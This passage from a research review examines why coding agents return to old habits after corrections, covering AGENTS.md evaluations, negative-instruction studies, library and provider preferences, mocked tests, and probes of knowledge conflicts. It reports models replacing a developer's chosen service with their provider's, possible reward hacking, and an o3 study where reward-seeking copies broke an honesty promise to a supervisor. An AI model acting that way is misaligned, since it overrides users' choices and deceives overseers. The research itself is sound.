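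The models were small or old even when the study came out. Ten were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, and the eleventh was GPT-4o mini. The researchers needed models that hadn't been trained on the updates, which ruled out newer ones. More importantly for reversion, each model wrote one short program immediately after reading the correction, and using the new function was the whole task. The study therefore tests whether a correction works at all, but not whether it would still hold twenty files later, while the agent is working on a different task.

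### Documentation the agent has to open

In a real project, the full correction is often in a file, and the agent has to decide to read it. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes tests of this with Next.js, the website framework Vercel maintains. The tasks focused on features new in version 16, which the models' training data didn't cover. Without help, an agent tends to write incorrect code or use older patterns.

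Vercel compared four set-ups:

| Set-up | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation in a skill | 53% |
| The skill, plus an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The skill had no effect by default because the agent never opened it in 56% of cases. An explicit instruction raised its use above 95%, but the results depended on the wording. When told it *must* invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and tended to miss details of the project. In one task it wrote the page correctly but forgot a required change to the configuration file. When told to explore the project first and then invoke the skill, it got both right.

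Vercel had expected skills to win. The AGENTS.md file that won held an 8-kilobyte index of where to find each document and an instruction to prefer the documentation to training data. Vercel says it won because the text is always present, so the agent never has to decide whether to look something up. That's only partly right, because the agent still had to choose a document and open it. But it always had a reminder that the documents existed and that its own knowledge might be out of date.

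The tests were also small. Every pass rate Vercel reports is consistent with a set of 19 tasks. If there were 19, the difference between 79% and 100% is four tasks.

A later change to the file shows how fragile the perfect score was. The original instruction was "Prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning for any Next.js tasks." Next.js 16 had replaced a file called `middleware.ts`, which handles requests before they reach a page, with one called `proxy.ts`. The developers wrote a new test that asked the agent only to log every request to the console, without mentioning either file. With the original instruction, the agent ignored the documentation, created `middleware.ts` and failed every time. Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval*, the note that accompanies the change, gives these results:

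| Instruction | Passed |
|---|---|
| "Prefer retrieval-led reasoning" | 0% |
| "CRITICAL: MUST read docs" | about 20–40% |
| "What you remember is WRONG" | 100% (6 of 6) |

This is a better example of an old habit than most of Vercel's other tasks because the agent had a familiar way to do the job. The original tasks had also included `proxy.ts`, and the agent had passed them all. The difference is probably that the new prompt described a goal without hinting that anything had changed. This fits Cipollone and colleagues' argument that a model looks things up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. If an agent already thinks it knows the answer, telling it to "prefer the documentation" doesn't help, but telling it "what you remember is wrong" directly challenges its confidence.

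The note attributes the improvement to "psychological doubt" in the model, but nobody tested that explanation. The new wording also added "STOP" at the start and an instruction to search the documentation before any task. Six runs are also very few. An instruction that worked only 61% of the time would pass all six about one time in 20.

Next.js kept revising its instructions for coding agents. In March 2026, Next.js (2026) shipped version 16.2 with a file that described the model's training data as outdated and the documentation as the source of truth. The version 16.3 text begins with "This is NOT the Next.js you know", followed by a warning about breaking changes and an instruction to read the relevant guide before writing any code. The development server now adds this text to AGENTS.md automatically when it detects a coding agent. The developers have retired their skills for general Next.js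 knowledge but still offer skills for multi-step tasks.

In Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, a results table from March 2026, all 12 models passed more of the 21 tasks with the documentation in AGENTS.md. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%, GPT-5.3 Codex from 86% to 100%, and Kimi K2.5 from 19% to 52%. According to a note under the table, however, the column of scores with documentation shows *additional* tasks that passed. If the developers only added successes, a task that passed without the documentation but failed with it wouldn't lower the score.

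Google got a much better result from a skill that teaches agents to use its current software development kits (SDKs), the libraries through which programs call its Gemini models. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) tested it on 117 coding prompts in Python and TypeScript. They counted an answer as a failure if it used an old SDK, so the test comes close to measuring the habit. Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on only 6.8% of the prompts without the skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 28.2% to 96.6% with it, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The older Gemini 2.5 models improved far less, which Schmid and McDonald attribute to weaker reasoning.

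Google's skill worked when Vercel's went unused because Google's set-up made the skill hard to miss. The model had only two tools, one to activate the skill and one to fetch web pages, and every prompt was about the subject the skill covered. An agent in a large project has many more things to look at, and most of its tasks don't mention the library that has changed.

Both companies were testing their own products. Vercel maintains Next.js, and Google made the SDKs, the skill and the models, so each had a reason to choose tasks that favored its remedy. Still, the gains are large, and Vercel published a result that went against the approach it had backed.

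Even if each piece of code has a 96.6% chance of using the new SDK, a project with 40 such pieces would have about a 75% chance of using the old one at least once.

### Telling a model what not to write

Many corrections are bans, such as "don't use this function" or "don't mock that service." A ban has to mention the thing it forbids, and that can backfire. Language models tend to give a higher probability to words already in their context, because words in ordinary text tend to recur. The meaning of "do not use X" therefore makes the model less likely to use X, but the mention of X works against this effect.

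In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured both effects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Rana used 2,500 prompts that each had one natural single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The prompts included idioms, facts, common-sense questions, creative prompts and some deliberately surreal ones. Rana first measured the probability that the model would give the expected word without restrictions, then added an instruction not to use that word and sampled 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in all.

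The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when its original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or higher. If *P* is the original probability, the curve that Rana fitted to the results is

probability of breaking the ban = 1 / (1 + *e*^(2.95 − 2.76*P*))

Working through some values shows how much the ban achieved on average:

| Probability without the ban | Probability with the ban | Ban divides the odds by |
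|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 17% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 39% | 14 |

This also supports the first view, because it provides the comparison that the deprecation studies lack. The same form of correction fails far more often against a strong prior than against a weak one, even though it cuts the odds most when the prior is strong.

The averages combine two very different outcomes. Rana classed a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word. Among prompts where the word had a probability of at least 80% before the ban, the ban lowered that probability by 90 percentage points in the successes and by only 19 in the failures. The two groups were almost equal in size. Part of the gap follows from the definition, since a word with a low probability can't be the most likely answer. But the gap also suggests that a ban tends to have either a large effect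 or very little, depending on the prompt. If the same is true of code, a rule could strongly affect the model's output in nineteen files and have almost no effect in the twentieth.

The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures. It also did so in 13% of the successes, though the word didn't become the top answer. Most of these increases happened with words the model had been unlikely to use. Among the 1,004 prompts with an original probability below 20%, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points in the 62 failures and lowered it by an average of 2 in the rest. Those effects roughly cancel, so banning unlikely words achieved almost nothing overall, which is a reason not to fill an instruction file with bans on things the model has never done.

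Still, the ban backfired outright in only a minority of failures. In 40% of failures, it clearly lowered the word's probability but not by enough, and in 33% it made little difference.

Rana also looked for the cause inside the model and found that successes and failures differed in the last six of its 28 layers, the successive stages of computation that lead to each prediction. For the forbidden words with the highest original probability, these layers lowered that probability to about 22% in the successes but left it at 86% in the failures. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so this can't explain the difference.

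Rana then tested whether those late layers carry the ban's effect. While the model processed a prompt with the ban, Rana replaced its internal state at one late layer with the state from the same prompt without the ban. In cases where the ban had worked, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 percentage points, so the ban had been suppressing the word. In cases where the ban had failed, the swap lowered the probability by up to 15 points, so the ban had been making the word more likely. The second result probably overstates how common backfiring is, because Rana chose prompts evenly across the range of the word's original probabilities, while most real failures involve likely words.

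An experiment with the party game Taboo suggests that bans can work better than this. The player has to describe a word without using five related words printed on the card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 194 Italian cards. When the prompt gave Gemma 3 4B only the word to describe, 34.0% of its descriptions avoided the forbidden words and their close relatives. When the prompt also listed the forbidden words, 91.2% did. The larger gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% when it could reason first, but only 72.2% when it couldn't.

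The two results are consistent if the outcome depends on whether the model has an alternative to the banned word. A Taboo player can always find another way to describe the word. Rana's model had to answer in a single English word when the only good one was banned, and there is no other one-word name for the capital of France. Coding corrections are usually closer to Taboo, since most banned functions have a replacement and the developer can name it.

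Tests on code also suggest that mentioning the old function does little harm if the replacement is there too. Wang and colleagues' comment named both functions, and GPT-3.5 switched 97% of the time. The self-check in *When LLMs Lag Behind* included a rule that the deprecated function must not appear, and 492 of 495 programs used the alternative. But neither study tried the same correction without the old name, so mentioning it may have done some harm that the replacement outweighed.

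Other differences make Rana's percentages hard to apply to code. The ban came right before the answer, which should have made it more effective, while a coding agent may read thousands of lines between a correction and the call it concerns. Function names are usually several tokens long, so a model that has written `datetime.` has already written part of the answer and must still choose between `now` and `utcnow`. A 7-billion-parameter model that answers immediately is also a poor proxy for a current agent that reasons before it writes. The gap between gpt-oss-20b with and without reasoning suggests that this last difference could be large.

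Rana recommends leaving the forbidden word out of the instruction where possible, but didn't test any alternative wording. For most coding habits, a developer can follow that advice by asking for the new pattern, as in "get the current time with `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`". If the model keeps using the old call, naming it is probably worth the risk, as long as the replacement is in the same sentence. If the instruction only bans `utcnow()`, the model has to find its own substitute, and an obvious candidate is `datetime.utcfromtimestamp()`, which Python 3.12 also deprecated.

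## Third view: training made the habit a preference

A model can know about an alternative, recommend it and still not use it. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to list the best programming languages for a low-latency trading platform, and the model put C++ first and Python fifth. When asked to write the initial code for such a platform, it used Python in all 100 attempts. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the model recommended C++ when asked.

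On the third view, many coding habits work this way, because training has left the model preferring one of two patterns it can produce. That would explain how Codex could correctly restate the rule against canned replies and then write another canned reply. It would also mean that fuller documentation won't help much, since the model can already state what the documentation says.

"Preference" here means only that a model writes one option far more often than another when it can produce both. That is also true in the first view, where the model matches the frequencies in its training text and so usually writes the common option. The third view adds that post-training made the habit stronger than frequency alone would have.

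### How training could create a default

Frequency in the training text sets a model's starting odds between two patterns, and post-training can then move those odds.

Human ratings are one way that training turns a habit into a preference. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the coding model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to like code with thorough comments and a check for every possible error, the model learns to write that way for everyone, including a programmer who wants three plain lines.

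Rewarding a model for passing tests can also strengthen a habit, even if nobody rewards the habit directly. The model makes many attempts at a programming task, a program runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If catching every error makes code crash less often, or using the library it knows best helps the model make fewer mistakes, training can strengthen those habits as it raises the pass rate. The habit of using mocks could easily grow this way, because mocks make tests easier to pass.

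A common version of this training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. If β sets the size of the penalty, the best solution for a choice between two options is

log(odds after training) = log(odds before training) + (difference in average reward) / β

This has the same form as Bigelow and colleagues' rule for evidence in the context. Suppose a model mocks the database in one test out of five, which is odds of 1 to 4. If mocking earns 0.3 more reward on average and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by *e*³, or about 20, which makes them 5 to 1. The model then mocks the database in 83% of tests.

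Suppose a developer bans mocks, and the ban divides the odds of the model using them by 100. The model would have broken the ban 0.25% of the time before this training, but breaks it 4.8% of the time afterwards. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest reward could turn an occasional slip into a regular one. On this account, a preference is just a prior that later training has moved. The first and third views then disagree about where the prior came from. Both could be right, particularly if reward training amplifies behaviour from initial training, as *Echo Chamber* (2025) argues.

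Post-training might also change how much weight a model gives to corrections in general, much as the choice of training passages did for T5 in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. If so, two models with the same prior could respond differently to the same correction.

### Familiar libraries and languages

The trading platform was one of five projects that Twist and colleagues chose because Python suits them poorly. They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models, and collected 100 answers from each model for each project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, although several had ranked it first or second. Models used the language they recommended most highly more than any other in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

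Their test of library choices used 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the library in the reference solution. The prompt told the models to use at least one external library. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks, and the three most common were always NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib. When a model imported NumPy for a task, the reference solution didn't use it in 35% to 45% of cases.

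The models also tended to pick older libraries over newer competitors. For computation tasks, they used pandas, which dates from 2010, 58% of the time and never used Polars, a similar library from 2020 that was gaining GitHub stars (a rough measure of developers' interest) twice as fast. For web servers, 88% of answers used Flask and 9% used the newer FastAPI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, using FastAPI slightly more often than Flask.

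Frequency could account for much of this, since a library released ten years before its rival has more code online. Twist and colleagues doubt that frequency fully explains the preference for Python. Python only recently became the most popular language on GitHub, so an even sample of the code there should produce a more balanced mix of languages. They suggest that model developers either favour Python when they assemble the training data or encourage it in post-training.

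That argument is weaker than it looks, because it should depend on how common Python is in text that resembles the prompt. Most of the language tests asked for short exercises with an explanation attached, and these are probably written in Python far more often than code in general is. One set of tasks came from comments in Java projects, and on those the two Claude models used Java more often than Python, so the default depended on the kind of task.

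An extra experiment by Twist and colleagues suggests that the default is also easy to shift. They told GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder to list the best languages for the task in order, then use the list to choose one. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in C++ every time. Across this prompt and two others that asked for some reasoning, the language the model had originally ranked first became its most common choice in 23 of 30 cases.

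GPT-4o-mini recommends C++ in one setting and writes Python in another, so it's hard to say which language it prefers. It wrote Python in 100 answers out of 100, yet a single line of its own advice was enough to override that habit. This fits a model that starts writing in the usual language before it has considered the alternatives. A correction to such a habit might work well while the model is attending to it and fail when the model is attending to something else.

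### Providers' own products

Comparing models from different companies better separates a trained preference from general popularity. Every model might pick Google's cloud storage simply because it is common in public code. But if Google's models pick it more often than other companies' models do, something about Google's training must be responsible.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, made this comparison with VIBench, a benchmark of 20 scenarios in which several providers offer comparable services, such as file storage or speech-to-text conversion. They tested ten models from companies with a stake in one of those providers, counting OpenAI's models as affiliated with Microsoft. The controls were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast, whose makers have no known link to any of the providers. A model's bias is the share of its answers that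 use the affiliated provider, minus the controls' share for the same provider.

With ordinary prompts, six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own side. The largest was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed by 12.2 for Amazon's Nova Pro and 7.9 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Some prompts listed the documented alternatives in random order. This didn't reliably reduce the bias, so unfamiliarity with the alternatives can't have been the reason for it.

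The bias grew when the models worked as agents, each writing a project of ten files. It reached 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.8 for Nova Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had used Google's services less than the controls did when answering directly, now used them 16.3 points more. Part of the increase might come from seeing the whole project at once, so Catal and colleagues had three of the models write all ten files in a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services 43.2% of the time that way and 79.0% as an agent, while GPT-5.4 Mini's rates were much closer, at 37.9% and 43.5%.

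An early choice of provider also tended to carry over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had used a Google service in a project's first file, Google's share of four later files with largely unrelated tasks was 90.3%. In another test, the researchers fixed the provider in the first file, either by supplying the code or naming the provider in the prompt. Three models mostly kept that provider in the later files, but more so when it was their own, by 28.0 points in one set-up and 20.0 in the other. An agent may therefore be quicker to drift from a choice it wouldn't have made itself, although nobody had told these models to use one provider throughout.

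This is the best evidence that differences in training produce different defaults, but it doesn't show that *post-training* is responsible. Google may include more of its own documentation and sample code in the initial training data, which would make this another case of frequency. Catal and colleagues say that they measured the choices and not the reasons for them, and that the results aren't evidence of intent.

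Models sometimes go further and replace a service that the developer has chosen. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case from the researchers' own work. One of them asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech-recognition library. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5 fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

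Zhang and colleagues then gave seven models existing code to debug, translate into Java, extend, test or clean up. They found 11,582 replacements in about 571,000 answers, an average of 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 3.9%. Replacements were most common in debugging and translation, and least common (0.3%) when the model only had to add tests or a new feature. Some of the replacements in translation were probably reasonable, because a Python library may have no Java version.

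The evidence that these replacements reflect a preference strong enough to override code in the context is mixed. Google was the most common replacement, at 14.9% of cases, and the rest were spread across many providers. The distribution of replacements was also not significantly related to the services the models chose when writing code from scratch, although the two should match if the models were simply returning to their favourites. Sometimes a model may just have rewritten more of the program than it needed to and picked a new service in the process. In a test with human participants, 87% didn't immediately notice the replacement and would have accepted the code.

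### Verbose and imperative code

Style is where human ratings could plausibly matter most, because many style choices have no effect on whether code passes its tests. Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, tested how well prompts control the length of code. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a Python command-line tool that checks a folder of data files and summarises them. The model worked under one of four system prompts, meaning standing instructions that come before the user's request:

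- no guidance on style
- instructions to write "the minimum code that works", with no unnecessary error handling or docstrings (descriptions attached to functions)
- two short functions as examples of concise code
- the instructions and the examples together.

Bohr collected 40 programs under each prompt. In a second turn, the model received its own program with a request to improve the code's "readability, maintainability, and error handling". Nearly all the programs worked, so differences in length mostly reflect style.

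| System prompt | Tokens in first version | Tokens added in revision | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2,560 | 266 | 10% |
| Examples | 2,036 | 268 | 13% |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 175 | 16% |
| Instructions and examples | 759 | 126 | 17% |

The generic request to revise lengthened the code under every prompt. Code written under instructions gained fewer tokens than code written with examples alone or no guidance, so Bohr concludes that instructions keep growth under control. But the code written under instructions grew more in proportion to its original length (last column, calculated from Bohr's figures). It isn't obvious which measure is right, because a new error check takes about as many tokens in a short program as in a long one, but a long program has more places that might need one.

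Either way, programs written under the instructions were still less than half as long after the revision as those written without guidance. Docstrings came closer to a relapse. Without guidance, practically every function had one. The instructions cut the share to 38%, and the revision raised it to 54%. But the instructions allowed docstrings where a function's purpose wasn't obvious, and a request for readability gives the model a reason to use that exception. The new error handling is even less of a relapse, because the second prompt asked for it.

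A developer can easily trigger this sort of conflict by accident. "Clean this up" or "make this production-ready" can be read as a request for the comments and checks that an earlier instruction ruled out, and it is unclear which instruction takes priority. Repeating the style rule in the new request would remove the ambiguity.

Longer sessions may show the same pattern. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The code became more verbose in most runs. Telling the agents to write good code made their initial code cleaner but didn't slow the decline in quality afterwards.

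Functional programming builds programs from functions that take values and return new ones, while the more common imperative style uses commands that change stored data. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 721 programming problems in Haskell, OCaml and Scala, which support functional programming, and in Java for comparison. The models often wrote imperative code in the functional languages. The most frequent style problem in Scala was the keyword `return`, which appeared 236 times. Scala functions automatically return the value of their last expression, so experienced Scala programmers rarely write `return`, while Java programmers use it all the time.

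Lang and colleagues also ran standard style checkers on the solutions that passed their tests and called a solution "clean" if it had no violations. GPT-5 solved many more problems than GPT-4o, but a smaller share of its correct solutions were clean. The researchers compare this to "reward hacking", in which a model scores well on what its training measures but falls short of what the developers wanted.

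The figures support a less worrying reading. The last column below is the product of the first two, which is the share of *all* problems with a solution both correct and clean.

| Language | Correct, GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Clean among the correct | Correct and clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 27% → 42% | 46% → 45% | 13% → 19% |
| OCaml | 36% → 52% | 61% → 44% | 22% → 23% |
| Scala | 39% → 58% | 77% → 57% | 30% → 33% |
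| Java | 44% → 61% | 63% → 51% | 28% → 31% |

GPT-5 produced at least as many clean solutions as GPT-4o in every language. The extra problems it solved were presumably harder, and harder problems tend to need longer programs, which have more chances to break a style rule. A fair test would compare the two models only on problems that both solved. Some of the violations were trivial, such as redundant brackets. The share of solutions that were clean also fell in Java, where an imperative style is normal, so the drop can't be entirely due to imperative habits.

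### Mocks in agents' tests

A short Python example shows how a mock can hide a broken program:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def charge(client, user_id, cents):
    result = client.create_charge(user=user_id, amount=cents)
    return result["status"]

def test_charge():
    client = Mock()
    client.create_charge.return_value = {"status": "paid"}
    assert charge(client, "u1", 500) == "paid"
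```

Suppose the payment company has renamed `create_charge` to `create_payment`. The program will crash the first time a customer pays, but the test still passes, because a plain `Mock` accepts a call to any method and returns whatever value the test sets. If the developer had asked the agent to use the new name, this test would also have hidden the agent's return to the old one. A mock built from the real client, with `Mock(spec=PaymentClient)`, would have caught the missing method.

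*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) looked for mocks in about 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025. The commits came from 2,168 public Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that had set-up files for a coding agent. The researchers attributed 48,563 of the commits to agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which often sign their commits as author or co-author. They then searched the test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake".

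Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. When they changed tests, they added mocks 36% of the time, compared with 26% for other commits. Agents' stand-ins were also less varied. Hora and Robbes counted how many of the 496 projects where agents had added mocks contained each type. Agents had used something called a mock in 95% of these projects, a fake (a simplified working version, such as a small in-memory database) in 32% and a spy (which records how the program calls it) in 33%. For other commits, the figures were 91%, 57% and 51%.

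Some of the 10-point gap comes from differences between projects. Agents do more of their work in new projects, which may use more mocks regardless of who writes the code. Among projects created in 2025, the rates were 34% for agents and 29% for others by the study's counts, which halves the gap. Comparing agents and people within the same project also shrinks it. In the 179 projects where agents were most active, the median rates were 36% and 28%, a small effect by the usual statistical standard. In 282 projects with less agent activity, they were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect.

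Developers may also give agents different work. They might ask an agent to write a whole set of new tests but make small repairs to existing tests by hand. New tests need new stand-ins, and a large commit is more likely to include at least one. The "other" commits probably include some AI-written code too, since not every tool labels its commits, and that would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

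Agents may have shown a narrower range of stand-ins simply because they made fewer commits. A project counted as using a type if it contained even one example, and people had usually made many more commits to it than agents had, which gave them more chances to use a fake or a spy. The names are also unreliable, because programmers often call any stand-in a "mock".

Hora and Robbes describe an earlier experiment that avoids the problem of different tasks. GPT-4o faced the same decisions about mocking as the developers of one large project, and it chose mocks more often than they had. Together with the comparison within projects, this makes it likely that models lean towards mocks, but the tendency looks modest.

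### What happened when someone gave an instruction

Most of these studies measured defaults, meaning what a model does when nobody has objected. Catal and colleagues and Lang and colleagues did this, as did Twist and colleagues in nearly all of their tests. A strong default may be hard to correct, or it may disappear as soon as a developer mentions it.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing a correction. They took 200 prompts with existing code, including many that had led a model to replace a service, and added different instructions. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

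| Added instruction | Answers that replaced the service |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Answer fairly and objectively | 44% |
| Don't change the service | 20% |
| Use this particular service | 10% |

Naming the service worked best, which fits the second view's claim that specific corrections work better than general ones. The vague appeal to fairness made replacements more common. But even naming the service cut the odds of a replacement only by a factor of about four, and replacements remained in one answer out of ten. The prompts were unusually difficult and the models were from 2024, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. The instruction also came with the task, so the experiment measures whether the model followed it at all, not whether it returned to the habit later.

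Twist and colleagues tested one instruction that went against a habit, telling two models to use only Python's standard library unless something else was strictly necessary. Both models imported external libraries noticeably less often, but the ones they did import came from the same familiar set.

For mocks, there is one suggestive case. The CLAUDE.md file of browser-use, a project for controlling web browsers with AI, contains the rule "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for the language model. Hora and Robbes found five commits in the project in which agents had added mocks. Three fell under the exception, and two apparently didn't. Those two may be reversions, but they may also predate the rule, and two commits are too few to estimate a rate.

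In Home Assistant, a home-automation project, agents added mocks in 61 of their 87 test commits, one of the highest rates in the study. But the project's instructions tell agents to mock external services, so the developers wanted at least some of those mocks.

### The evidence on rewards

There seems to be no published experiment showing that reward training makes models write more mocks or more defensive code. People infer this effect from what the rewards measure and how the models behave. Hora and Robbes suggest that mocked tests may be easier to generate, and Lang and colleagues mention reward hacking, but neither team trained a model or compared one before and after post-training.

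The evidence on length is slightly better. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study of training on human ratings in which most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. It also cites a study of a flaw in GRPO, a popular algorithm for training on test results, that makes answers longer, especially wrong ones. But neither study examined code quality, as the review points out, and a model that writes longer explanations won't necessarily write longer functions.

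Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examine the mechanism more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, followed what it believed its grader (the program that scores its answers) would reward, even when users or the company wanted something else. They used copies of o3 saved at different stages of its reward training, before any safety training.

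To find out, they gave the model false beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents saying, for example, that the grader rewards defensive code while users prefer code that stops at the first error. They trained another copy on documents saying the reverse. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured

gap = log-odds of defensive code when the grader prefers it − log-odds of defensive code when users prefer it

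If the copies write defensive code 70% and 40% of the time, the gap is log(3.5), or about 1.25. A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers did the same for two other neutral choices, between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of building a list.

The gap, averaged over these three choices and 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during reward training, though more clearly on some tasks than others. It changed much less when the documents set users against the company's leadership and no grader was involved. Reward training had made the model more sensitive to the grader's apparent preferences, even on points of style that don't affect whether code works.

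In a related experiment, the model's context included a promise to a supervisor to be honest, but the model could finish its task only by breaking that promise. A copy from late in training broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the same promise depended heavily on what training had taught the model about rewards, and the third view requires the same to be true of corrections.

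The experiment still differs greatly from a case where a developer bans mocks. The researchers planted the beliefs about the grader, so the results don't show what o3 would have believed by itself, or that its real grader favoured defensive code. The model also learned users' style preferences from training documents about developers in general, not from an instruction in the session. The copies tested were intermediate versions that users never saw.

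Reward training may also have made mocks more likely simply because attempts with mocks passed more often, without the model having any idea what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from reward-seeking, and their method wouldn't necessarily detect it. The difference matters for corrections because a model that follows its grader might stop using mocks if it believed that graders penalise them, while a model with a reinforced habit would probably keep using them.

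A direct test would start with two copies of the same model after initial training. Researchers would reward both for code that passes its tests, but give one copy no reward for tests that mock a dependency they could have used directly. They would then tell both copies not to use mocks, give them a long project and count the mocks each one still wrote. Without a comparison like this, initial training remains a plausible source of the habit, because public code is full of mocked tests. In Hora and Robbes's sample, about a quarter of the test commits not credited to agents added mocks.

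## Does the model register the conflict internally?

A model that writes `utcnow()` after a developer has told it not to may have failed at one of two points. Its internal state may not mark the call as unwanted, in which case a clearer or fuller correction should help. Or the state may contain that information, and the fault may lie in the steps that choose the next token, which override it.

To tell these apart, researchers look at a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A language model works in layers, typically a few dozen. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads that list and adjusts its numbers by adding to them or subtracting from them. After the last layer, the model turns the list for the most recent token into probabilities for the next token.

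### Banning functions the model has just used

Bae and colleagues looked for signs of a conflict in three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a notice that something in its own Python solution was deprecated, then posed the problem again. To produce the notices, a program listed the functions and operators in each solution, and a template turned one of them into a notice. Some notices said that a function had been "deprecated and removed", and others said the same of an operator. A third kind named a replacement that worked identically, such as `new_sorted` for `sorted`.

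A program sorted the new answers by the names they contained. After a plain ban, it only had to check whether the old function was still there. After a replacement notice, an answer could contain the old function, the new one, both or neither. The figures below add up the working and broken programs in each group:

| Model | Old function kept after a plain ban | After a replacement notice: old only | Both | New only | Neither |
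|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 95% | 83% | 4% | 2% | 11% |
| 3B | 84% | 76% | 4% | 9% | 11% |
| 8B | 83% | 52% | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Even the 8B model used the banned function in about 83% of its answers and kept banned operators 89% of the time. When the prompt named a replacement, the 8B model was much more likely than the smaller models to mix the banned code with the replacement, and none of the mixed programs passed the tests.

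Naming a replacement seems to have helped the 8B model modestly, although Bae and colleagues suggest that it may do harm. The old function appeared in 66% of all answers when the notice named a replacement, compared with 83% after a plain ban, and the share of answers that were working programs without it rose from 14% to 19%. Among the answers that avoided the old function, a smaller share worked when a replacement was named (55%, compared with 81%), but there were more such answers. For the 3B model, naming a replacement slightly lowered the share of working programs without the old function.

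These are high rates of reversion for a correction that comes right before the task. But the models are small, and the notices were often hard to believe. Python is unlikely to drop a basic operator, so ignoring such a notice may not be a fault. The strength of the memory clearly mattered too. When Bae and colleagues tried the same method on facts, the 8B model still gave a country's true capital 99% of the time after reading a sentence that named another city. For Olympic gold medallists, whose names it had presumably seen far less often, it kept its original answer 9% of the time.

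### Probing for a conflict

The models' answers can't reveal whether the notice registered before the old function won. For that, Bae and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read one piece of information from a model's activations. They did this separately for each layer:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save *h*, the residual stream at that layer for the first token the model generates.
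2. Label the prompt according to whether it involves a conflict.
3. Find the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best predict the label with P(conflict) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability.
4. Test the probe on the 20% of prompts left out of its training.

If the probe classifies the prompts accurately, a flat boundary in activation space separates the two kinds. The activations therefore contain the information needed to tell them apart, though the model may not use it.

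The probes reached 100% accuracy on code in all three models, by layer 12 at the latest. On facts, accuracy rose more slowly across the layers, reaching between 97% and 99% in the last one. At face value, the models register the conflict almost perfectly, but it mostly doesn't affect their output.

The code result is less impressive than it looks, because the labels probably record whether the prompt contained a conflicting statement or a true one, whatever the model went on to write. Bae and colleagues describe the label as the source the model's answer relies on, memory or context, but the labels appear to match the mix of statements in the data. The code set holds 234 conflict statements and 234 true ones. In the two sets of facts, about 67% of the statements are conflicts, and the probes for facts start at 66–67% accuracy in the first layer, which is what a probe gets by always answering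 "conflict".

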